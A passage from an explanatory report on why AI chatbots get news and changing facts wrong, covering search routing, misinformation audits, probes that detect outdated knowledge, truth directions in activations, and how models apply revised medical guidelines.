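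WIRED called this "expected behavior" for a model with an old cutoff. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disagrees, and has the better case. Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5 and got a correct answer based on a web search. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the fault was probably in how ChatGPT decided when to search. Live searches cost money and slow down answers, so companies use automatic *routing* to decide which questions need one. They don't publish how this routing works. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had classified the question as "likely fraud" and sent it to a weaker model.

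This was one question on one morning, so it can't show how often routing fails. In the test with search turned off, which shows the effect of such a failure, each chatbot's accuracy on the English questions fell by between 31 and 46 percentage points.

### Poor sources in the first hours

Searching helps only if somebody has already published something reliable. After Maduro's capture, supposed photographs of him under armed guard spread before the US government had released any official picture of him in custody. *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, from the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, traced some of them to Google's image tools. A chatbot that searched that morning would have found true reports of the capture alongside fake pictures of it.

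Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested what chatbots say before and after good evidence appears. From February 2026, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim just before publishing their fact-check, and again afterwards. In the first five months they listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after, though one entry can cover several models. Most of the errors concern pictures and videos. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane, then corrected themselves once the fact-check was out.

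Two Gemini models kept describing an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani but then denied that he was mayor of New York. Mamdani won the mayoral election a year after Grok 4's training cutoff, so the denial probably came from outdated knowledge.

Several corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, which is good evidence that the fact-checks helped, but it is harder to tell how much of the overall improvement they explain. Other outlets may have debunked the same claims in the meantime, and Full Fact had no comparison group of claims that it asked about twice without publishing a fact-check. Asking again can also help. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026) that chatbots usually improve when he tells them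 to look at the evidence again.

More searching can also expose a chatbot to planted stories. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots on ten false claims from the news. NewsGuard words each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025). NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that chatbots repeated 35% of the claims in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. But beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reported that the share of prompts chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same year.

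| Round | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Corrected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Chatbots both spread and corrected more falsehoods in August 2025 than a year earlier. NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence attributes the rise in false answers to live searches, which sometimes return pages planted by propaganda networks. NewsGuard's "fail rate", which counts refusals as failures, fell from 49% to 35%. Whether that is progress depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. An AI judge faces the same trade-off when deciding whether to withhold a verdict.

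The figures also vary widely between rounds. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a fail rate of 25%, down from 40% in June, and the rate rose to 35% in August. The choice of claims probably explains more of this variation than changes in the chatbots, because each round uses only ten claims and the chatbots are unlikely to have changed that much in two months. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate of repeated claims at just over 28% in January 2026.

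A chatbot can avoid some planted stories by checking where they come from. NPR reported that when researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT's answer noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. In a separate test in Mandarin, NewsGuard found that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that over a third of Taiwan's population had signed.

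### Good sources and bad reasoning

If most errors begin with the search, a model should do much better when someone else finds the evidence. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 15 models and more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, summarizes the results as macro-F1 scores.

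Without any evidence, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models that reason at length before answering gained only 0.06 on average, and some did slightly worse. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found anything useful. Scores more than tripled on average when each model received the summaries that best matched the claim from a database of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, and the best system reached 0.90, up from 0.27.

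This shows that models can follow a good fact-check once they have it. It is much weaker evidence of how they would judge a new claim, because the summaries came from the same articles that explained the ratings, and no such article exists when a rumor first appears. The experiment is closer to Full Fact's second round of questions, asked after publication, than to its first round.

The low scores also make the models look less accurate than they are, because a model that calls a claim "False" gets no credit when PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire", though most readers would take the same message from both. Old claims are easy to check with web search, since PolitiFact's verdict is already online, and the models that searched cited PolitiFact more often than any other source.

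Bad reasoning still accounts for some errors. Suzgun and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro overrode the evidence it had retrieved in 21% of its wrong answers, compared with 6% to 10% for the other chatbots. An answer can also include an important caveat but place it too late. Meta AI told a user that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The magazine had not reported this, and the story came from a fake video that pro-Russian sites spread. The chatbot didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

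The three causes need different fixes. A missing search is probably the easiest to fix, since a company can change its routing. Better reasoning would have prevented fewer than a fifth of the errors in the BBC test. Poor early sources are the hardest problem, because a chatbot can't retrieve a correction that nobody has written. But it can label reports as unconfirmed and name their origin, as ChatGPT did with the petition.

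### Why failure rates differ so much

Published failure rates for chatbots on news range from about 14% to 90%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what auditors count as a failure. Three audits report rates under both a broad and a narrow definition, and in each the broad rate is more than twice the narrow one.

| Audit | Broad measure | Narrow measure |
|---|---|---|
| EBU, October 2025 | 45% had a serious problem with accuracy, sources, opinion or context | 20% had a major problem with accuracy |
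| Forum AI, May 2026 (election questions) | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 36% had at least one factual error |
| Dewey Square Group, October 2026 (voting rules) | 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate | 5.9% could mislead a voter |

DW, which took part in the EBU audit, reported that journalists from 22 broadcasters reviewed answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions were ordinary, such as why Justin Trudeau had resigned, according to Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news*. Sourcing was a large part of the problem. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Chatbots Get Nearly Half of News Content Wrong, Study Finds* reports sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers. A true answer can still fail if its link leads to the wrong page.

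Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care and foreign affairs. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the 90% figure in the headlines covers only the election questions. It also includes accurate answers that Forum AI considered biased or poorly sourced. Another finding matters more for anyone who uses a chatbot as a judge: the most polished answers with the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain hidden factual errors, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Suzgun and colleagues likewise found no significant link between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was right.

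Expectations also affect the headlines. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard gave six chatbots 30 questions based on 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. The chatbots corrected the story about three quarters of the time, and NPR wrote in its headline that they "did surprisingly well". NewsGuard had found the same share in July 2025 and reported it as a 25% fail rate.

NPR had reason to be more positive, because it also tested ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood, and an AI answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the story at all. By these criteria, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. The test was also easier in one respect than NewsGuard's usual rounds, because it left out prompts designed to get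 around safeguards. NewsGuard had already written fact-checks of all 15 stories, so the chatbots had a better chance of finding a correction than in Full Fact's first round.

NewsGuard's rounds and the NPR test use only false stories, so a chatbot that denied everything would get full marks. ChatGPT's denial that Maduro had been captured would have counted as an excellent correction if the capture had been a hoax. An audit needs to mix surprising true stories with false ones to catch chatbots that deny real events as well as those that repeat false claims. Fortune (2025) reported that eight AI search tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of queries, but the task was to identify an article's headline, publisher, date and web address from an excerpt, not to judge whether a story was true.

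Auditors also test different versions of a product. Full Fact tested the models through the companies' developer interfaces, and two of its three Gemini models were from an older generation. Google objected that these were out of date, and said that its website debunked the same claims when Google tried them. But Google ran that check after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when the fact-checks were already online, so it doesn't show how the website would have answered on the first day. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had sent links to social media posts instead of the images themselves, which may have made fake pictures harder to recognize.

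The most recent of these figures come from October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. The consulting firm Dewey Square Group tested seven AI services for a nonprofit, using questions about how to vote. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes an NPR report, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Election offices publish such dates well in advance, so the error more likely came from an old page or Claude's own outdated knowledge than from a shortage of reliable sources.

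## Can a model tell that its own knowledge has expired?

A chatbot that searches only some of the time needs a way to tell which of its answers may be out of date. A language model computes a probability for each word it could write next, and it is probably guessing when it spreads these probabilities over many words (high *entropy*). This measure of confidence can miss outdated answers, because they were correct when the model's training text was written. Many texts written before September 2022 called Tom Wolf the governor of Pennsylvania, and few contradicted them, so Llama 2 could learn his name as firmly as a fact that is still true. It would probably give the same name if asked again.

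Elbadry and colleagues, who reported Llama 2's answer, tried to catch such errors by flagging answers with entropy above the 80th percentile. This method missed 55% of the answers that named someone who had left the post before the model's cutoff. About 31% of these outdated answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer.

Models become more cautious about recent claims, but not cautious enough. In *RealFactBench*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had seven models label claims true, false or unknown, and compared the results for claims from before 2024 with those for claims from 2025. The table shows four of the models. The *Matthews correlation* is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guesses.

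| Model | Macro-F1, before 2024 | Macro-F1, 2025 | Correlation, before 2024 | Correlation, 2025 | "Unknown", before 2024 | "Unknown", 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 48.7 | 0.41 | −0.02 | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.9 | 45.4 | 0.36 | −0.07 | 8.3% | 29.8% |
| Moonshot-V1 | 68.6 | 51.6 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 6.9% | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.9 | 64.4 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 5.6% | 9.0% |

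GPT-4o answered "Unknown" almost four times as often on the later claims. It still gave a verdict on 71% of them, with a correlation of about zero. The cutoff may not explain the whole drop. The full collection mixes rumors and news events with general knowledge, such as the most common eye color, and the later claims probably include less of this easy material.

Web search raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 on the whole collection from 64.5 to 83.8. But to save money, Yang and colleagues used search only on claims that the model had initially got wrong. Search corrected 53% of these errors, but it had no chance to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

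### Five kinds of answer

Elbadry and colleagues looked for a better signal in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer while it processes text. They took 1,342 facts with dated histories from Wikidata, covering heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organizations and owners of companies. They turned these into 3,511 questions about particular years between 2010 and 2026.

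With τ for a model's training cutoff and t_now for the date of the Wikidata snapshot (April 27, 2026), a fact φ has drifted for that model if

a\*(φ, τ) ≠ a\*(φ, t_now).

This definition doesn't depend on whether the model ever learned the earlier answer. The researchers sort the model's answers into five categories. Suppose a team had coach A until 2020, coach B from 2020 to 2023 and coach C since then, and somebody asks who coaches it in 2026.

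| Model's cutoff | Has the fact drifted? | Model's answer | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | No | C | Stable-correct |
| 2024 | No | A or B | Anachronism |
| 2022 | Yes | A | Stale recall |
| 2022 | Yes | B | Obsolete-current |
| 2022 | Yes | D, who never coached the team | Confabulation |

Of the three answers listed for the 2022 cutoff, only B was correct at the cutoff. A was already two years out of date. Llama 2's answer about Wolf is obsolete-current.

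The six models the researchers tested knew little about these facts. When a fact had drifted, about 72% of the wrong answers they sorted into these categories were confabulations, in which the model gave a name that matched nobody on record, rather than an outdated answer. Gaps in Wikidata may account for some of these.

### Training the drift probe

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. The researchers recorded the activations h at the point where the model began its answer, and trained the probe to estimate the probability of drift as

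σ(w · h + b),

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the estimates fit the labels from Wikidata. The researchers used 80% of the facts for training and the rest for testing. They kept all questions about a fact on the same side of this split, so that the probe couldn't succeed by memorizing the fact's label.

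The drift probe's *AUROC* is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen drifted question higher than a randomly chosen question that hasn't drifted. A perfect probe gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. The drift probe reached between 0.80 and 0.93 on the six models, while eleven methods based on confidence, consistency or correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56.

Elbadry and colleagues attribute most of this difference to confident outdated answers. The many invented names probably contributed too. If a model guesses equally often about facts that have changed and facts that haven't, low confidence can't separate the two groups.

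A probe could also score well just by using the year in the question, because answers about later years are more likely to have changed. AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98 when the researchers included all years, so they based their main results only on years after each model's cutoff. The year may still help the probe, because the labeling procedure in the paper's appendix depends on who held the post in the year of the question. Under that rule, a question about 2026 is more likely to count as drifted for Llama 2 than one about 2023. But removing time words from the questions lowered AUROC only from 0.919 to 0.881.

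The researchers then tested whether the drift probe was only detecting correctness or uncertainty. They trained similar probes for both and found that the drift probe's weights were almost perpendicular to theirs, with cosines of at most 0.09 (0 is perpendicular and 1 is the same direction). This is weak evidence that the drift probe detects something else, since unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. In a better test, they deleted the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations and retrained the drift probe. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.002, so it must use other information.

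### What the probe may be reading

A model's weights can't contain the name of a governor elected after its training text ends, so the probe must be detecting something that was already there at the cutoff and makes a later change likely. The simplest candidate is how often the post gets a new holder.

Elbadry and colleagues tested this with a *volatility baseline* that ignores the model altogether. If a post changed hands ρ times a year before the cutoff, and the question is about time t, the baseline's score is

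1 − exp(−ρ(t − τ)).

Two years after the cutoff, the score is 63% for a club that has replaced its coach every two years and 18% for a company that has replaced its chair every ten years.

On the 92% of questions about posts that had changed hands before the cutoff, this baseline reached an AUROC of 0.709, better than any of the confidence-based methods. The drift probe reached 0.905 on the same questions, but part of its lead came from telling coaches apart from owners. When the researchers scored each of the four kinds of fact separately, the baseline averaged 0.743 and the probe 0.882. On the remaining 8% of questions, the baseline couldn't rank the posts, while the probe reached 0.777.

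They also simulated a system that can look up only 20% of its answers.

| How the system chooses what to check | Share of stale facts found |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Disagreement between repeated answers | 24% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |
| Entropy of the first word | 45% |
| Volatility baseline | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

The order is more informative than the exact percentages. The accuracy figures for this simulation imply that the models got about 65% of the answers right without any checking. In the full dataset, only 7% to 22% of a model's answers fall in the stable-correct category, so the simulation must have used easier questions or marked them more leniently.

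Volatility explains a good part of the probe's success, and a better baseline might explain more. Elbadry and colleagues' baseline ignores how long the current holder has served and when the next election is due. Llama 2's training text could have shown that Wolf's second term would end in January 2023, and similar hints exist for a coach on a losing streak or a chair near retirement. The probe also did best on facts that often appear near dates in a large public collection of training text, with an AUROC of 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest. We would expect this if the probe reads a forecast based on what the model learned about the post.

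A model's activations may also show how recently it learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts about people with invented names, one set after another. A linear probe distinguished people in the earliest set from people in the latest with over 90% accuracy, even for people not used to train the probe. But developers usually mix text from different years, so models don't learn about events in the order they happened, and this signal probably explains little of the drift probe's success.

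Elbadry and colleagues also argue that the probe reads something specific to each model. They asked pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher drift score in at least 97.5% of cases. However, they had trained each probe on labels set by its own model's cutoff, and they don't report holding these questions out of training. One pair of models shared 985 questions, or 28% of the dataset. That is more than the test set would normally supply, since it held only a fifth of the facts, so the probes may have learned many of these labels in training.

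If the probe detects the model's forecast of what will change, it can still help a judge decide which claims to check. It can flag predictable changes, such as the end of a governor's term, but not unexpected ones, such as foreign troops capturing a president.

It is also unclear how well the method would work on current systems. The six models have between 2 and 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, so they are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Training a probe requires examples of facts that changed after the model's cutoff, and few of these exist for a newly released model. The three models with the latest cutoffs had the lowest scores, between 0.80 and 0.83. Probes trained on the original four kinds of fact had an average AUROC of 0.785 on 14 new kinds. All of these facts come from a database of posts, owners and titles, so the results are weak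 evidence of how well the method would work on medical guidelines or scientific findings.

### What year does a model think it is?

A model also needs to know how much time has passed since its cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures which year a model treats as current in two ways. The *declarative* year is the one the model writes when asked for the current year. The *associative* year is based on how the model continues phrases such as "In 1960 there", with different years in place of 1960. It is the first year for which "was" and "were" are less likely to come next than "is", "are" and "will".

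In 13 models not yet trained to follow instructions, the associative year was on average within 0.85 years of the training cutoff. The declarative year settles later, when developers train the model on example conversations. Before that stage, the small model OLMo2-1B gave widely different years depending on how the researchers asked, but afterwards it always gave 2023, its cutoff year.

A model can state the current year correctly while its associative year, the one its verb tenses fit, is different. The researchers trained a version of OLMo2-1B to use a date in its instructions, then tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250 as the current year. It stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its associative year matched only 1.7% of the time. When told that it was 2058, for example, the model wrote 2058 but used verb tenses that fit 2030. Most of the larger and newer models showed the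 same gap. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B stated the right year every time, but its associative year matched in only 1.1% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B had the best result for the associative year, at 53.3%.

The 1.7% figure is less worrying for an AI judge, which doesn't need to believe that it is 1900. The OLMo model's associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so its roughly six exact matches all came from those twelve years, for which about half of the attempts succeeded. Van Adrichem and colleagues also didn't test whether the wrong tense leads to wrong verdicts. Still, a model that repeats today's date correctly may not apply it to everything else it knows, which may partly explain why stating the date helped so little in the Japanese fact-checking test.

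### Reading truth from activations

An overseer might hope to read the truth from a model's activations instead of its written answer. Researchers have found *truth directions* in these activations, along which true statements separate from false ones. They also use probes for these directions to check whether a model has absorbed a fact written into its weights. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth of the model's 32 layers onwards, the probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

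In layers 4 to 10, the same probe classified true sentences containing "not" as false and false ones as true. This problem disappeared in the middle layers, but others remained. A probe trained on statements about two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements that required counting among five cities. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Adding the prompt "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one Poulis and colleagues had found without it.

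Irrelevant surrounding text can also change a probe's output. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), the researchers trained some probes on statements without context, then added another sentence before each statement. An unrelated or garbled sentence often changed the probe's output about as much as a relevant one did. Training with relevant context reduced this effect but didn't remove it. A judge that searches the web would often face this problem, because many of the passages it retrieves are irrelevant.

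Researchers disagree about how general these directions are. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that different tasks have different directions and that probes often fail to transfer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found better generalization in a more capable model. Its probes generalized to none of six topics on Llama-2-7B and to all six on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though it counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The choice of training examples may explain part of the disagreement. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of lying on Llama-3.3-70B scored only about 0.28 on other kinds of truth, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each.

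Better training examples wouldn't solve the problem of changing facts. A truth probe can at best show what the model's training text supports, and Llama 2's text supports the claim that Wolf is governor. In Elbadry and colleagues' comparison, two existing methods for reading truth from activations detected drift with average AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. New events may be even harder, since *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that truth probes rely on a statement's superficial resemblance to the training text.

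### When should a judge search?

Searching every time would avoid having to decide when to search, but it adds expense and delay, and it can make some answers worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search generally made models more accurate on questions that had an answer, but less likely to say when a question had none. A judge that searches must therefore be able to return "not enough evidence" when the results don't settle the claim.

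ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture showed why a judge should always search when checking claims about events after its cutoff, however confident it is. The system around the model should supply today's date and enforce this rule, because the model can't reliably tell the date on its own.

For older facts that may have changed, the volatility formula gives a rough guide to whether a search is worthwhile. Suppose a post gets a new holder every six years on average and the cutoff was two years ago. The chance of a change is 1 − exp(−2/6), or 28%. If a search would correct four out of five outdated verdicts, it prevents an error 23% of the time, so it is worthwhile unless its drawbacks exceed about a quarter of the harm that a wrong verdict does. For a country's capital, the same calculation gives well under 1%, and a judge can usually answer from memory.

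A judge can estimate how changeable an answer is from the wording of the question alone, without access to activations. Pletenev and colleagues trained a small classifier to do this, and it reached an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4.1. A model's uncertainty correlated only weakly with whether the answer could change (0.17 to 0.35). If developers have access to activations, a drift probe could refine the estimate, but they should first test it on their own model and on the kinds of claims that model will judge.

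A claim with an old reference time may also need a search. Who governed Pennsylvania in 2014 is settled, but later trials may have changed the conclusion about whether a drug tested that year works. Neither the volatility formula nor the drift probe was designed for changes in evidence. A judge should therefore search for newer evidence on medical and scientific claims, even if the underlying facts haven't changed since its cutoff.

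## Do models follow newer evidence when they are given it?

Searching for newer evidence helps an AI judge only if the judge uses what it finds. Medicine is a good field for testing this because medical bodies publish dated reviews and guidelines and later revise them, so researchers can compare the old advice with the new.

### What models answer from memory

Cochrane, an international nonprofit, pools the studies of a treatment in systematic reviews and updates many of these as new trials come out. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) turned 16,501 Cochrane reviews into questions, each with a verdict of Supported, Refuted or Not Enough Information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 questions more than once, and its verdict had changed on 512 of them. In 2011, for example, it found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in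 children. By 2019 the evidence supported a benefit, though perhaps a small one.

The researchers asked eight models the 512 questions without giving them any documents. They scored the answers once against the newest verdict and once against the verdict it had replaced.

| Model | Macro-F1, old verdicts | Macro-F1, new verdicts | Answers matching the old verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
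| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

Six of the eight models agreed more with the old verdicts than with the new ones, and Vladika and colleagues conclude that models rely on outdated knowledge. But a judge that picked verdicts at random would score about 33 against either set and match the old verdict a third of the time, so most of these models were close to guessing. The scores are stronger evidence that the models didn't know the new verdicts than that they remembered the old ones.

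Older findings have an advantage in training data because they have had longer to spread across the web. The titles of older reviews appear more often in OLMo 2's public training text than those of newer ones. Retrieval helped somewhat. For each question, the researchers searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and gave the models the abstract of the first result. This raised the scores of five models by 3 to 16 points, but the best still reached only 42.

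A judge may also need to know what doctors used to recommend, for example to assess a complaint about treatment in 2018. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions written from pairs of old and new guidelines. When a question asked about the older guideline and gave its year, models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on the current one. The researchers also gave two models access to ToolUniverse and Biomni, which let a model search the medical literature.

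| Model and search tool | Accuracy on current guidance | Accuracy on past guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

GPT-5 got about half of the questions on past guidance wrong, even with its better tool. In one case, it found the right guideline but still answered incorrectly. Guan and colleagues attribute this error to conflicting pages from a web search.

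They also asked models, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether an old and a new recommendation each agreed with the latest guideline as of that year. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new at the right time for only 2 of 55 pairs. The test is strict, since each pair requires 54 answers, and the model must endorse the old recommendation even for years before the old guideline came out. But these flaws can't fully explain such a low result.

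### Recognizing a revision and applying it

A model that doesn't remember a revision might still apply it correctly when given the new text. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, using ChronoEvo, a collection of 1,709 changes to individual recommendations from 308 guideline updates.

There are twelve kinds of change. The most common is a new recommendation (541). The others are changes to diagnosis (177), procedures (164), doses or schedules (152), the strength or certainty of a recommendation (149), thresholds (116) and monitoring (76); extensions to more patients (104); restrictions to fewer patients (65); removals (75); replacements (73); and other changes (17).

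Zeng and colleagues used three evidence conditions. In the *closed-book* condition, the model gets only the clinical topic. In the *prior-only* condition, it also gets the earlier recommendation and its year. In the *full-evidence* condition, it gets the earlier recommendation and passages from the updated guideline, and is told to update the recommendation. The main results come from the full-evidence condition, where the model doesn't have to remember the change or search for it.

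GPT-5 graded each answer on three criteria. An answer *recognizes* the revision if it reflects the direction or meaning of the change. It is *correct* if it is clinically consistent with the new recommendation. It *fully applies* the revision if it includes every clinically important part.

Suppose a guideline used to say "Scan all adults with the condition every year" and now says "Scan adults over 50 with the condition every two years, preferably by ultrasound."

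| Model's answer | Recognized | Correct | Fully applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan all adults every year. | No | No | No |
| Scan all adults every two years. | Yes | No | No |
| Scan adults over 50 every two years. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scan adults over 50 every two years, preferably by ultrasound. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second answer has the new interval but would lead to younger patients getting scans that the guideline no longer recommends. The third gives sound advice but leaves out the preferred method.

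Zeng and colleagues tested 14 models, including these six:

| Model | Recognized | Correct | Fully applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Some gap between the first and last columns is inevitable, because fully applying a revision requires more than recognizing it. In Qwen3-4B's 32-point gap, about 11 points come from answers that reflected the change but gave wrong advice, and about 22 from answers that were correct but incomplete. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14 models, the figures are about 6 and 14 points.

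Most failures were therefore omissions. Few answers kept outdated guidance (5.9% for Qwen3-4B). Longer recommendations were harder to apply in full, and the researchers had asked for concise answers, which may have led the model to leave things out.

The gap between recognizing a change and fully applying it was widest for replacements, where different advice takes the place of the old. Qwen3-4B recognized 94.5% of replacements but fully applied only 41.1%, while it fully applied 72.0% of removals. Removals are plausibly easier, since a model can apply one just by saying that the advice no longer holds. But there were only 73 replacements, and the differences among the twelve kinds of change were not statistically significant overall.

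The researchers also told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated guideline over the earlier recommendation. The share of answers that kept outdated guidance fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share of correct answers rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that fully applied the updated guideline barely changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Telling a model which source to prioritize doesn't help much if it already uses the right source but leaves out one of its conditions.

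GPT-5 extracted the revisions, verified them and graded the answers, so its mistakes could have affected every stage. As a check, two physicians graded 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers without seeing GPT-5's grades. They found that 92.3% recognized the revision, 79.3% were correct and 52.0% fully applied the revision. GPT-5 had graded 57.3% of the same answers as fully applying it, so its figures for the whole collection may be slightly too high. Of the 144 answers the physicians called incomplete, 61 were also clinically wrong.

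A fact-checker rarely has to reproduce a whole recommendation, but whether a claim is true can depend on the part that a model drops. A judge that used only "every two years" from the invented guideline would support the false claim that a 40-year-old should have a scan every two years.

### Training on contrasting answers

Training can make a model better at telling current guidance from plausible alternatives. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) paired current cancer recommendations that Qwen3-4B rejected with the answers it preferred. They turned these pairs into four kinds of training question: short-answer, fill-in-the-blank, multiple-select and *extended matching*. In extended matching, several patient cases share one list of possible answers, so the right answer for one patient is a wrong option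 for another.

The researchers asked the trained models to assign a cancer stage to each of 1,992 cases from a US cancer registry, using current rules. Training on matching questions raised accuracy from 57.6% to 64.8%, while training on the other formats raised it to between 61.5% and 62.7%. Two retrieval methods reached only 59.6% and 60.0%. Matching questions were also the best format for a Llama model.

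The experiment compares four formats for contrasting the current recommendation with the model's own answer. Because all four include this contrast, the experiment can't show how much the contrast itself helps. Some of the model's answers may also have been errors rather than former guidance.

The study shows how an outdated answer key can make a helpful update look harmful. Experts checked two parts of MedGUIDE, an older test, and found that 92.2% of its liver cancer questions but only 43.8% of its lung cancer questions still agreed with current guidelines. Training on matching questions raised the model's liver cancer score from 63.1% to 82.1% but lowered its lung cancer score from 32.7% to 23.2%. On the lung cancer cases from the registry, which have current answers, the same training raised accuracy from 44.8% to 58.4%.

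### Outdated documents in the search results

ChronoEvo identifies the new text for the model. A real search may return both old and new pages, and the old ones may match the question just as well. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, then gave models passages from both versions. Each passage showed the date it was last modified. *HoH* also gave the models the current date and instructed them to prefer the most recent information.

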